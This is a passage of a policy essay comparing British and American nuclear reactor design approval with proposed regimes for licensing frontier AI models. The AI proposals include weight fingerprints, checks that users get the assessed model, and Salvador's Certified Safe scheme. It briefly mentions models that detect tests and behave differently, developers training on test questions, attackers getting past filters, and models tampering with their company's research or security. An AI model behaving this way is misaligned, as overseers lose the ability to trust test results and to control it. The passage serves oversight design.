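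The effect on the schedule is only partly documented. In 2012 Georgia Power, Vogtle's largest owner, pushed back the expected opening dates by seven months, to November 2016 and November 2017. It blamed late approval of the certified design, not the steel bars, and did not expect at the time that the delay would affect the plant's cost.

The second example is much smaller. An acceptance test in the Vogtle licence required the operator to pressurise a tank system with nitrogen and measure the flow. The plant's nitrogen system was unfinished, so the operator wanted to use compressed air to complete the test sooner. The NRC considered air technically acceptable, but the acceptance tests were legal requirements, so the operator had to request both a licence amendment and an exemption. The NRC later concluded that the test had never needed to specify the gas. It did not estimate the cost or delay.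 In another case, the operator needed an amendment to edit a bibliography, because the NRC had designated the whole document as Tier 2*.

Average review times for amendments rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, then fell after managers set targets in 2017. The NRC later introduced a faster procedure for simple requests, and completed two of them in 46 and 63 days. The operator could also ask to go ahead with a construction change while the NRC was still reviewing it. If the NRC did not object, work could continue, but the operator would have to undo the change if the NRC refused the amendment.

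The NRC concluded that its oversight had not unnecessarily delayed construction. In *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned*, a presentation for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, Nichol (2022) attributed an 11-month delay to the design approval and an eight-month delay to the licence. Both delays came before the main construction work, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Vogtle 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023, more than six years after the revised date. A five-month stoppage over steel bars accounts for little of that delay.

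The fixed design did make the end of the project quicker, because it gave the operator and the NRC an agreed list of acceptance tests for the finished plant. The operator of Vogtle 3 reported on 29 July 2022 that it had completed all the tests, and five days later the NRC authorised it to load fuel and begin operation.

### A draft design reference for an AI model

An AI design reference would begin with the weights, which a regulator can identify by a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a computer file. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters might fill two terabytes, but their hash under the widely used SHA-256 formula is 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that has the original hash.

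A model's behavior depends on more than its weights, so the draft below also covers the software and instructions around them. It assumes the developer runs the model on its own servers.

| Item | What to record | Can the developer freeze it? | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A fingerprint for every model in the service, and the rule that decides which model answers a request | Yes | Recalculate the fingerprints |
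| System prompt | The full text, with gaps for details such as the date | Yes in the developer's own products, but business customers write their own | Compare it with the text in a sample of requests |
| Tools | The version and permissions of each tool | Yes, but not the web pages or files that a tool retrieves | Inspect the settings and attempt forbidden actions |
| Safeguards | Fingerprints of the filters, the thresholds at which they act, and what staff do about alerts | Only for short periods, because attackers adapt | Compare fingerprints and repeat a fixed set of attacks |
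| Inference settings (how the trained model runs) | The degree of randomness, numerical precision and maximum computation for each answer | Yes | Rerun a sample of requests |
| Fine-tuning access | Who may train the model further, on what data, and with what tests afterwards | The rules, but not the models that result | Compare the list of fine-tuned models with training records |
| Usage limits | Who has access, how many requests they can make, and how long an agent may run unattended | Yes | Examine account records and try to exceed the limits |

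The Vogtle nitrogen test shows why such a document needs careful wording. Converting a model's weights to a different file format will change the fingerprint even though the numbers are the same. The regulator should therefore define the fingerprint by the numbers in a standard order, so that changing the format does not require approval. Storing the weights at lower precision to save money should produce a new fingerprint, because it changes the numbers and can change the model's answers.

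Safeguards need a looser rule, because a developer who learns of a way past a filter should not have to wait for the regulator before fixing it. The design reference could set a minimum performance, such as the share of a fixed set of attacks that the filter must catch. The developer could strengthen the filter at once and send the regulator the new fingerprint and test results afterwards, but would need the regulator's agreement before weakening it.

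For most other changes, the British method of sorting by effect would suit AI better than the American tiers. A tier that covered the whole system prompt would treat an edit that corrects a spelling mistake the same as one that lets an agent make payments without asking. But sorting by effect relies more on the developer's judgement, so the regulator would need to check a much larger sample than 11. New weights should always go in the highest category, because their knock-on effects may reach everything the model does.

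The design reference would also have to show which version of the model the evidence applies to. Westinghouse had not linked its calculations of how the AP1000 would behave in accidents to the British design reference, so ONR and the company put a lot of effort into confirming that the calculations applied to the right version. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing one version of a model during training and releasing a later one. Every test result in the safety case should therefore include the fingerprint of the weights and the settings the testers used.

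An AI regulator could also be stricter than ONR about promised features. ONR had some reason to give Westinghouse credit for equipment it had not designed in detail, because ONR would see the design again before construction. An AI developer can build and test a filter before release, so it should get no credit for one it has only planned.

### Checking that users get the model that was assessed

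A developer might serve a different model to save money, for instance by switching to a smaller one at busy times. It could also do so by accident, if the engineers who update the service do not know that a design reference exists.

An inspector can easily confirm that the approved weights are stored on the developer's servers, but this does not show whether the developer uses them to answer the public's requests. Some chips can produce a signed record of the software and data they have loaded, which shows what a particular machine was running, provided that the chip is secure. The inspector must still establish that every request went to a machine that produces such records.

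The inspector could also use the service anonymously and compare its answers with those of a reference copy. If the developer diverted one request in a hundred to another model, the inspector would have to send about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of reaching that model even once. A single odd answer would prove little, because a model's answers to the same request usually vary somewhat at random. The inspector would have to compare large numbers of answers statistically, and might still miss a model that closely imitated the reference copy.

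A stronger check would use the developer's own records. Each day, the developer would give the regulator a fingerprint of its log of requests and answers, so that the developer couldn't alter the log later without being detected. The inspector would then pick entries at random and use the reference copy to calculate how likely the assessed model was to have produced each answer. A run of very unlikely answers would point to a different model or different settings. The inspector would have to allow for small differences in rounding between machines.

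The anonymous requests would make this check harder to cheat. The inspector would know exactly what some of the log should contain, so a missing or altered entry would show that the log was false. But the developer would have to store conversations long enough for the inspector to examine them, and many users would reasonably object. The regulator could limit the loss of privacy by working on the developer's premises and keeping only the results.

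None of this would work for a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can check that a downloaded copy has the right fingerprint, but the person running it can change the system prompt, remove the filters and ignore the usage limits.

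## The BWRX-300 assessment and the 2026 reforms: shorter and partial reviews

British ministers have decided that approving a reactor takes too long, and the regulators are rewriting GDA in response. Since 2019 the regulators have already let vendors stop after the fundamental assessment in Step 2, an option meant for small reactors and early-stage designs. In December 2025 the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, became the first design to finish GDA this way.

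Atkin (2025), in *World first as GE Vernova completes Step 2 generic design assessment*, puts the total time at just under two years, about half of it spent on initiation. Earlier designs took up to five years.

### What "no fundamental shortfalls" means

The regulators announced that they had found no fundamental shortfalls in the BWRX-300. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025) defines a fundamental shortfall as one that could prevent ONR from permitting construction of a power station based on the design. A DAC is a stronger statement than this finding, because it rests on the detailed evidence.

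ONR had much less information than in a full assessment. Its inspectors covered 21 technical topics, but the vendor, GE Vernova Hitachi, submitted only about 280 documents, roughly a twelfth of the number GNS submitted in Step 4 for the UK HPR1000. GE Vernova Hitachi described the design as an advanced concept. It had modelled and analysed the main reactor and turbine buildings, but much of the rest of the plant existed only as a set of requirements.

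Three Regulatory Observations remain for a future project to resolve. They concern the diversity of the control systems (also a concern in the UK HPR1000 assessment), decommissioning, and leaks of cooling water that the reactor's valves cannot shut off. ONR agreed a resolution plan for each. The Environment Agency has a separate concern about how the plant would sort radioactive waste. The company proposes to keep that part of the design unchanged, but Atkin warns that the company may have to change it if it cannot justify the choice.

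Nobody plans to build a BWRX-300 in England or Wales, according to the Environment Agency's *GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 completes Generic Design Assessment*. If a company wanted to build one, the regulators would have to assess the design in detail before allowing safety-significant construction or issuing environmental permits. The vendor could return for Step 3, or a future operator could provide the same information for a particular site. The regulators would also have to examine later changes, because GE Vernova Hitachi submitted a fixed version of the design, mostly dating from March 2024, and kept developing the reactor for customers abroad.

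That continuing work limits how long the British findings stay useful. ONR warned that if the vendor waits for a British project before addressing the gaps, the design may be too mature to change without significant cost and delay.

The assessment was quick partly because it left out the most laborious step and partly because the vendor delivered a complete set of documents at the start of Step 2. ONR had already assessed a related reactor, the UK ABWR, so it concentrated on what was new. It also drew on the work of American and Canadian regulators, who were examining the BWRX-300 at the same time. For example, the submission was weak on "break exclusion zones", stretches of pipe that designers treat as so unlikely to break that they don't need the usual protection. ONR decided that the weakness was not fundamental, because the Canadian regulator had asked for more evidence and credible solutions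 were already emerging in Canada.

### The complaint about cost and delay

The pressure for wider reform came from a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, which the prime minister had asked to review nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and identified five regulatory causes: too many regulators with no clear leader, decisions out of proportion to the risk, laws that put process before outcomes, indecisive government departments, and companies with little financial reason to resist unnecessary requirements.

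One of his examples is a type of backup system that recurs in GDA. The French reactor on which Hinkley Point C is based has two separate control and protection systems. The designers added a third, which does not use computers, to meet British expectations. It needed 76 more equipment cabinets in each of the two units and, together with stricter air-conditioning requirements, added two floors to the buildings that house the safety systems. The design took over a decade, and the changes added hundreds of millions to the project's cost. Fingleton does not estimate how much risk the backup removed, so the example shows that national differences are expensive but not that this requirement was disproportionate.

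In another example, a company told the taskforce that it had rejected a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would object. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked. Early, informal advice might have prevented this.

*Realising the Fingleton Review*, a report by the think tank Policy Exchange, argues that ONR can assess only a few designs at once, so its queue helps to determine which technologies compete. The report wrongly treats GDA as compulsory, but its point about capacity would apply more strongly to a compulsory AI scheme. A regulator with enough staff to examine only two models at a time would decide which companies could sell first.

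*Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) commits the UK government to implementing Fingleton's recommendations by the end of 2027. The government plans to create a Nuclear Commission to settle disagreements between regulators, and to pass a law allowing ONR to consider national security, climate and economic growth. It will also define in law when the cost of a safety measure is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit, the test on which ALARP depends. In the foreword, the prime minister insists that the programme "is not deregulation".

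### What the regulators changed in May 2026

Fingleton had asked for decisions on a design within two years and on a site licence within another year. In May 2026 ONR, the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales (NRW) adopted the two-year target for assessing a design, but excluded Step 1 (initiation). They argued that this step involves no assessment of the design and that its length depends partly on how well the vendor has prepared. The two years start when a vendor passes a readiness review and enters Step 2, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Redesigning nuclear regulation* (2026).

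Steps 2 and 3 previously had an indicative length of three years, so the target saves one year. A vendor that spends a year on initiation should still expect the whole process to take about three years. The BWRX-300 review does not show the target is achievable, because its two years included initiation and left out the detailed assessment.

To make the two-year target realistic, the regulators are tightening the entry criteria for Steps 2 and 3. They want a stable design and a full set of documents at the start. If the vendor then changes the design significantly, or delivers late or poor documents, the assessment will take longer. The regulators have not promised to decide after two years on whatever evidence they have.

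The regulators also acknowledged that some developers now apply for a site licence without going through GDA. Earlier guidance had assumed that a design would complete Step 3 first. The regulators now apply common expectations to both routes. ONR needs about as much confidence in the design as Step 2 would provide before it grants a site licence, and information equivalent to Step 3 before it allows safety-related construction. Developers can therefore choose when and with whom to have the assessment, but they still need it before safety-related construction can begin.

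ONR also offers smaller reviews. It gave the company Last Energy early feedback on three areas of the PWR-20, a reactor the company wants to build in South Wales. ONR's *First of its kind preliminary design review completed* (2025) reports initial confidence that the company understood what regulators expected in those areas. ONR added that the review did not replace a generic or site-specific assessment.

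The regulators intend to combine early advice and GDA in a single framework by spring 2027, and they hope eventually to issue one joint decision on each design. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes the other changes, made or planned, that they reported to ministers in September 2026.

### Using a foreign regulator's work

In May, ONR, the Environment Agency and NRW published a second policy, *Leveraging international regulators' assessments*. Previously, a vendor had to show how material written for a foreign regulator met British expectations. Now the British regulators will ask their foreign counterparts directly what they examined and how they reached their conclusions. The British regulators still "cannot simply adopt another regulator's decision or judgement".

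How far they rely on foreign work depends on three tests:

- **Information:** Can they see the full assessment and discuss it with the people who wrote it? A heavily redacted report or a short summary will save them little work.
- **Equivalence:** Did the other regulator use similar standards and examine the subject as closely?
- **Significance:** How serious would a mistake be, and how new is the technology?

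In two cases from before the policy, ONR did different amounts of its own assessment. Holtec's SMR-300 reactor uses standard fuel and control rod assemblies that are already in service around the world and had been assessed by the American regulator. They matter greatly to safety but are not new, so ONR mainly confirmed that Holtec would use them within their proven limits. The BWRX-300's reactor building uses steel and concrete modules, which are new to British reactor buildings. American and Canadian regulators had assessed this construction method together. ONR studied their work, held workshops with them, and examined a sample of issues itself, including some they had not yet considered.

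Sharing the information can be slow. ONR told Fingleton's taskforce that it had taken two years to get an export licence for its work with the American regulator. The government has since offered ONR ten-year licences and £1.3 million to help it and the Environment Agency develop a framework for recognising foreign assessments. In August 2026, ONR reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published a toolkit for regulators who want to reuse each other's reviews.

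### Whether faster review is less safe

One objection is that inspectors with less time will check less. They could meet a deadline by sampling less of the evidence, without lowering any written standard. This objection is reasonable, since ONR ran short of time on the AP1000 even without the new target.

Relying on other regulators carries a different risk, that one regulator's mistake spreads to several countries. Fingleton favours much greater reliance, but calls for transparency, clear criteria and robust challenge to protect safety, public trust and independence. Foreign regulation is also changing. A new American route for licensing reactors, in force since April 2026, drops the requirement for a separate aircraft impact study, and Stephenson Harwood reports that the US regulator is expected to approve designs within 18 months. Britain would need to repeat its equivalence test as American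 practice changed.

The regulators reply that their standards are the same. In *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment*, ONR promises a simpler process "without compromising on safety standards". In S&P Global's *'Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026), Mike Finnerty, the chief nuclear inspector, spoke of a "real urgency" to give companies more certainty, but also of maintaining strong standards and public trust.

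This is a fair answer for the parts of the reform that remove duplication or make vendors prepare properly. It does not settle how thoroughly inspectors will check, and the government is separately changing how regulators apply the standards. For example, ministers object to ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, and ministers may be right that tightening safety at such low doses wastes money. But loosening the target could leave a reactor designer with less to do, even if the legal dose limits stayed the same.

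There are no results yet to settle the argument. A vendor that entered Step 2 on the day of the May announcement would have until May 2028 to complete the assessment.

### Whether an AI developer could meet the entry conditions

An AI developer can provide a stable design by leaving a model's weights unchanged once training ends. It would not do so for two years, because rivals would release several better models in that time. Providing full documents at the start is harder, because the most important evidence comes from testing the finished model.

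A regulator could divide the documents accordingly. During training, the developer would submit whatever did not depend on the result: its capability limits, testing methods, security arrangements and plans for monitoring users. The regulator could settle disagreements about these early and reuse its conclusions for the developer's next model, much as ONR reused its work on the UK ABWR. The shorter final review would start only when the developer supplied the fixed weights and their test results. Submitting a half-trained version, as GE Vernova Hitachi submitted an unfinished design, would give the regulator useful practice but not replace tests of the model the public will use.

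The government would also have to say when the review period starts. It could advertise a 30-day review of AI models and still leave developers waiting months for their applications to be accepted as complete. A regulator that decides when an application is complete can meet almost any target by delaying that decision, so it should publish the waiting time as well as the review time.

### An early statement about a model

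The BWRX-300's result suggests that a regulator could make a limited statement about an AI model before the developer finishes it. The regulator would report whether it had found anything in the plan that could prevent approval.

A regulator could identify some fundamental shortfalls from the documents alone. For example, a developer might intend to publish a model's weights while its safety case relies on monitoring conversations for misuse. The monitor would not cover downloaded copies, so the argument would fail whatever the test results. The developer would benefit from learning this before paying for training. The regulator could also object to a test plan that gave the model too few tools or attempts to show what it could do.

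The statement could not cover abilities that nobody had yet measured. It should therefore name the version of the plan it covers, list the open questions and expire when training ends. Like a DAC, it would also need to be followed by a compulsory decision. If a developer could release its model after the early statement alone, customers might reasonably take "no fundamental shortfalls" to mean that the regulator considered the model safe.

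### Relying on another country's AI tests

Britain and the United States have already tested AI models together. Their government AI safety institutes, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed in April 2024 to work on tests jointly. Later that year they examined two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For the Anthropic model, they ran separate but complementary tests of its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published a joint report. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Neither institute could approve or block a release, so this was shared research rather than one country relying on the other's regulatory decision.

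Such reliance would be easier for AI than for reactors in one respect, because two countries' institutes can compare fingerprints of the weights to confirm that they tested the same model. The BWRX-300, by contrast, needs different electrical equipment in Europe and North America. A finding that a model can help a novice make a weapon should hold in both countries. Findings about safeguards are less likely to apply in both, because the developer may use different filters or offer different tools in each market.

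The three British tests would still be useful. On information, an institute would need the full records of its partner's tests, but some of the most important results, such as those on biological weapons, may be too sensitive to share. On equivalence, it would need to know how hard the testers had tried, since a model may fail a task in ten attempts but succeed when given a thousand. On significance, an institute might accept a partner's result on a familiar, low-risk ability but repeat any test on which the whole safety case depended.

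One British rule would need to change for AI. The nuclear regulators will use a foreign assessment only if the vendor can see it too. This is fair to the vendor and does no harm, because a reactor cannot be trained to pass an inspection. But an AI developer that saw the test questions could train its model on them, even by accident. The institutes would have to show the developer enough to challenge a result while keeping some questions secret. Each institute should also withhold a few questions from the other, so that a single leak would not spoil both sets of tests.

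## The Certified Safe proposal: a full approval process for AI models

When the British and American AI institutes tested models together in 2024, neither could stop a release. Researchers had already proposed giving a regulator that power. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed licences among the ways a government could make developers meet safety standards. Its 24 co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though co-authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

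The paper suggests licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models. A company would need a deployment licence to release a model and a development licence to train one. The paper gives three reasons for regulating early: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is released, and models spread quickly. It also warns that licensing could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with AI.

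A year later, *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), written by a Harvard undergraduate, worked out such a regime in detail. It proposes a Federal AI Administration within the US Department of Energy, whose approval a developer would need before training a large model and again before anyone uses it. Lawyers and policy researchers call this approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator agrees.

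Salvador took most of the procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft, and some of it from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles, adds the American nuclear regulator to the list of models. None of these models is GDA, which Salvador never mentions. He cites nuclear power mainly as an industry in which approval held back innovation, though he concedes that regulation may not be the only cause.

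Salvador chose aviation partly for its record of two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That record makes certification look better than it is because it leaves out accidents abroad. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, after the FAA had certified the type, and Salvador himself recounts that during certification Boeing hid what it knew about unsafe systems.

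### Five phases and their gates

The process has five phases. Between them are gates, points at which the developer may not go on without the regulator's agreement.

| Phase | What the developer needs to pass the gate | Nearest part of GDA | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideation | A report of the computation it plans to use | The vendor's application | Large models must enter; GDA is voluntary |
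| Before training | A Training Authorisation | Steps 1 and 2 | GDA never gives permission to build |
| Training | A list of requirements, a test plan and the finished model | The safety case and the agreed scope | The regulator writes the requirements; in GDA the vendor writes the claims |
| Compliance | Evidence that the model meets every requirement | Step 3 and the DAC | The approval is legally binding |
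| After deployment | No further gate, but continuing duties | The DAC's ten-year life and the operator's site licence | The approval has no fixed expiry date |

The compute report is meant to screen out most projects. Only models that will take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train continue through the approval process, although the regulator can also require this of a smaller model with unusual features. No known model had reached that threshold when Salvador wrote. During this phase, the developer also talks informally with the regulator about which designs and abilities the developer could later show to be safe.

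To get a Training Authorisation, the developer submits the model's architecture, training data and planned uses, and a timetable of the computation each training stage will take. Together, these are close to a design reference in GDA. The developer must also describe its safety measures and the security of the data centre. A board of officials and independent experts reviews the application. GDA assesses the design separately from the site, but under this proposal the regulator approves both together, because where a company trains a model affects how easily somebody could steal it.

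The most original part of the application is a set of forecasts. Salvador would have developers predict how well each checkpoint (an intermediate version of the model saved during training) will do on standard tests, with a range of tolerance. The safety measures would have to cope with a model somewhat more capable than forecast.

During training, the developer tests each checkpoint against its forecast. If a result falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security. The board can halt training in extreme cases, for example if the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through and is still expected to improve a lot.

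Meanwhile, the regulator takes the lead in writing the Certification Basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer writes a plan of the tests that will show it meets them. The FAA's equivalent lists can be very exact. A two-engine aircraft on its take-off path must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet, and emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds "special conditions" for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. An AI regulator could add similar conditions if a checkpoint turned out to be able to use the internet unaided.

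Writing the requirements during training saves months and lets the regulator adapt them to the model as it develops. But both sides then negotiate the requirements while the results come in, so even without dishonesty they could settle on ones this model will pass. The developer may also have spent hundreds of millions of dollars before it knows everything it has to prove. Salvador expects a standard code to supply most of the requirements in advance. Once written, that code would reduce both problems.

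In the compliance phase, the developer runs the tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. Testers must try to elicit the model's worst behaviour, using any method that would be available to users. The regulator has full access to the weights. It repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones, and builds up a set of private tests over time.

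If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat a representative share of the tests, or ask for approval for a narrower use. The developer cannot leave the failure to be resolved after approval. Salvador's scheme has no equivalent of an Assessment Finding, which is sensible because there is no separately licensed operator to resolve what the developer leaves open.

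After release, the regulator and the developer test the model again as people discover better ways to use it. The developer reports harms and near misses, inspectors visit, and the regulator can impose fines or withdraw the approval. Fine-tuning to fix a safety problem requires notice and some retesting, but usually not a pause in service. Salvador sees no need for regular renewal of the approval because developers replace their models so quickly.

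### The deployment card and the site envelope

A developer that passes the compliance phase receives a model deployment card, which states the conditions for using the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The card for a chatbot might allow access through the company's own app and API, forbid publishing the weights, require monitoring for misuse and name the data centres that may run the model. It may also include a procedure for shutting the model down in an emergency.

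The card's closest equivalent in GDA is the generic site envelope. Both documents limit an approval to the conditions that the assessors considered, and both let an applicant accept a narrower approval in return for having less to prove. A reactor vendor can assume only weak earthquakes, which makes its safety case easier but reduces the number of sites where it can build. Similarly, an AI developer that cannot show its model is safe for the public could ask for a card that covers only a few trained customers.

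The reactor envelope and the model card differ in what happens when someone goes outside their limits. A company that wants to build a reactor outside the envelope must show ONR that the design still works there, and ONR will assess the actual site before construction starts. A customer who uses a chatbot for something outside its card may not know that the card exists, and no inspector will check. The developer can enforce limits that its software controls, such as which tools the model may use. But it can enforce a limit on what the model is used for, such as "not for medical advice", only if it can recognise that use from the conversation.

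The narrowest card also poses a difficulty. Salvador reasonably suggests that a model for trusted employees alone could face fewer requirements on bias than a public one, but he argues elsewhere that internal use carries some of the most substantial risks because outsiders cannot see it. The regulator should therefore base the requirements on the dangers of each setting rather than assume that fewer users mean fewer requirements. An internal card might drop most of the bias tests and add several on whether the model could tamper with the company's own research or security.

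### Why the first approval comes before training

Engineers know a lot about how steel, water and uranium behave, so ONR can find serious faults in a reactor from drawings and calculations. An unfinished reactor also contains no fuel, so if the regulator discovers a problem late, it has lost time and the vendor has lost money, but nobody has been exposed to radiation.

AI developers have much weaker methods of prediction. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, to estimate how accurately a model will predict text after a given amount of training, and from that they estimate its test scores. Salvador acknowledges that this does not reliably predict abilities that appear suddenly. The regulator therefore has to test the trained model, and by then the developer has a complete set of weights on its servers.

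Once training ends, anyone who steals those weights gets a working model without paying to train it. Salvador cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found developers' security inadequate and doubted that even large investments would keep out the best-resourced states. The company's own engineers could also start using the model as soon as it is trained. A regulator that intervened only at public release would be too late to prevent theft or internal use.

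This is a strong argument for checking security before training, but a weaker one for approving forecasts. Salvador thinks developers will forecast honestly, because a high forecast obliges them to buy security they don't need and a low one risks a pause. But a developer that expects pauses to be rare may still prefer to forecast low. He would also accept wide tolerances for unusually novel models, whose abilities the regulator most needs to know in advance.

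A regulator could handle security and forecasting separately. Salvador would let it certify a data centre in advance, up to a stated level of security, so that any developer using the centre would already meet much of the security requirement. The regulator could also collect forecasts and learn how accurate they are before making permission to train depend on them. Salvador says a new regime might begin with approval at release and add approval before training when models become more tempting to steal.

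Because the Training Authorisation is permission to start building, it resembles the nuclear hold point before the first safety-related concrete is poured more than it resembles anything in GDA.

### Writing requirements for a model

Salvador rates twelve practical objections to his scheme as shallow, blurry or deep. A deep objection needs much more work before approval regulation can succeed. He rates five as deep, and says that perhaps the most threatening of all is the difficulty of writing a list of requirements such that any model meeting every one is safe to release.

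He wants the requirements to be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but these aims conflict. A maximum rate of biased answers on a published test is specific and easy to demonstrate, but a model could meet it and still be biased in ways the test does not cover. "The model must not help anyone cause a catastrophe" covers far more, but no experiment could show that a model meets it. He advises a new regulator to begin with broader principles and make them more specific as it gains experience.

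Aviation regulators base many of their requirements on imagining what could go wrong. For instance, pilots might fall unconscious, so the FAA requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. Salvador gives three reasons why this approach would work less well for AI. Regulators have little experience of serious AI accidents to guide them. They may assume that no future accident will be much worse than the worst so far. And failures can combine, so a model can meet each requirement separately and still be dangerous.

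ONR's inspectors have more grounds for judging a design, since they can cite agreed standards and earlier reactors that met them. They can also demand an analysis like the UK ABWR's, which estimates the risk of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts.

Engineers can look up failure rates for a reactor's pumps and valves, but a trained model has no such parts. Salvador describes a proposal in which assessors would assign a probability to each claim in the safety argument, such as 99.7% that the model does not show racist behaviour when making decisions, and then combine these probabilities. If an argument needed 50 independent claims to be true, each with a probability of 99.7%, the chance that all of them held would be only 86%. Assessors would also have to rely largely on judgement to set the individual probabilities.

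Testing alone cannot supply the missing figures for rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 conversations, testers need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, all similar to those users will have. The target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is far beyond what anyone could test directly. Even the figures for more common events are doubtful if a model can detect a test, because it may behave differently in real use.

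Salvador therefore rates the problem of measuring risk as blurry, not deep, because a regulator may not need precise numbers. One alternative he mentions is in effect ALARP, applied once the risk is below a clearly unacceptable level. The developer would then not have to prove an absolute figure. But ONR can apply ALARP to reactors because engineers broadly agree on what further measures a reactor might have and what they would achieve. An AI inspector could reasonably ask why a developer had not added a second monitor, but it would be harder to say how much risk that monitor would remove.

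### What safety engineers say about AI safety cases

If nobody can write a complete list of requirements, a regulator might ask the developer to make its own argument that its model is safe, as ONR does. Salvador includes this option for requirements too abstract to test directly, and suggests presenting the argument in a standard type of diagram that engineers use for safety cases.

Specialists in safety engineering think that AI researchers have adopted the name of the safety case without much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object above all to the timing of AI safety cases. British nuclear regulation has used safety cases formally since 1965, and engineers are meant to begin one at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and explain why the developer may release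 it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. Testing an engine by firing birds into it is only one of many steps in showing that they made those decisions carefully.

For an AI model, those earlier decisions might include removing material on dangerous pathogens from the training data, or declining to develop a type of model that performs better but whose reasoning nobody can follow. A safety case started after training can describe the consequences of these choices, but it comes too late to influence them.

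Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyber-attack directly with evidence, without the reasoning that should connect the two. The template shows that the model failed some hacking exercises but doesn't explain why this rules out every new kind of attack. They also object to a suggestion that regulators might turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, because the method is supposed to let developers make the argument that suits their system. The same objection applies to much of the Certification Basis.

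Their most damaging point is that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in dangerous industries, but that experience does not support the AI version if it drops the practices those industries rely on.

The AI researchers partly address this criticism in the papers under discussion. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss safety over a system's whole life. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on release but note that developers could adapt their method to decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues accept that the tests in this literature are rigorous and that nobody intends to produce rubber stamps. They also anticipate the defence that frontier AI is too new for established methods, and answer that the older lessons still apply.

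That defence is partly right. An engineer can calculate what a thicker turbine blade will do, but a developer often cannot say what a change in training will do until it has tried it. The safety case for a model will therefore have to rely more on tests than the case for an engine does, but it should still include other evidence. For example, a developer can record that it removed the pathogen papers, then test whether the model has become worse at answering questions about pathogens. An inspector who has both the record and the test result can be more confident than one who has only the test result.

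Some AI researchers have a different complaint. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks that writing safety cases is bad for developers' judgement and that they should focus on collecting evidence. A company that sets out to prove its model safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should consist of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. This answers the complaint in principle, but a company with a release date will be tempted to write a case that only argues its model is safe. Salvador's process guards against this better than most, since a regulator watches the training and runs its own tests.

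### Secret use, a moving threshold and delay

The remaining deep challenges are enforcement, scope and speed. A company might release a different model from the one the regulator approved, or secretly use an unapproved model internally. Salvador worries more about secret use as AI becomes more valuable. His main remedy is to protect and reward whistleblowers. Volkswagen had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices to cheat emissions tests, and regulators found out in 2015 when an employee ignored instructions and told them.

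He also expects companies to follow the rules because they will soon need approval for their next model, and a regulator that has caught them cheating will examine that model more strictly. This should deter ordinary corner-cutting, but it would be much less effective if a company believed that one unapproved model could put it permanently ahead.

He worries less about secret training, which he rates as a shallow problem, because it requires a very large data centre and in 2024 an executive order required owners of such centres to report their location and capacity. The government has since revoked that order, as Mark and Scher record, so without a replacement the problem is deeper than he thought.

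As chips and training methods improve, any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to reach. Salvador quotes a projection that matching a model trained at the computation threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. At a steady rate of decline, it would cost about $12 million in 2026. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to catch dangerous models that need less computation. GDA avoids this dilemma because only a few companies design power reactors and ministers decide which designs to accept.

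Salvador suggests several tiers, with only a reporting duty at the bottom and the full process at the top. This would help with the workload but would not solve the dilemma, because a small model trained by an efficient new method could fall into the lowest tier and be as capable as one that had gone through all five phases two years earlier.

The last deep challenge is delay. Salvador takes encouragement from the FDA, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But he also says that no company's lead in AI lasts longer than a year, so an 11-month review would use up nearly all of even the longest lead. Overlapping the paperwork with training should make an AI review much shorter, but he leaves the timetable for the applicant and the regulator to negotiate and does not estimate how long the final phase would take.

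### American constitutional limits

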